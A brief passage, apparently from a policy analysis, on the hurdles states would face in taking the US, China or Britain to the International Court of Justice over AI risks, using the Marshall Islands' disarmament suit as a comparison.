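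Even a perfect letter would not bring the United States or China before the Court. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is a more realistic defendant, although since 2017 it has required six months' written notice of any claim. When it sued Britain, the Marshall Islands could rely on the country's treaty promise to negotiate disarmament. No AI treaty contains a similar promise, so exposed states would first have to obtain one or persuade the judges that customary law already imposes a similar duty.
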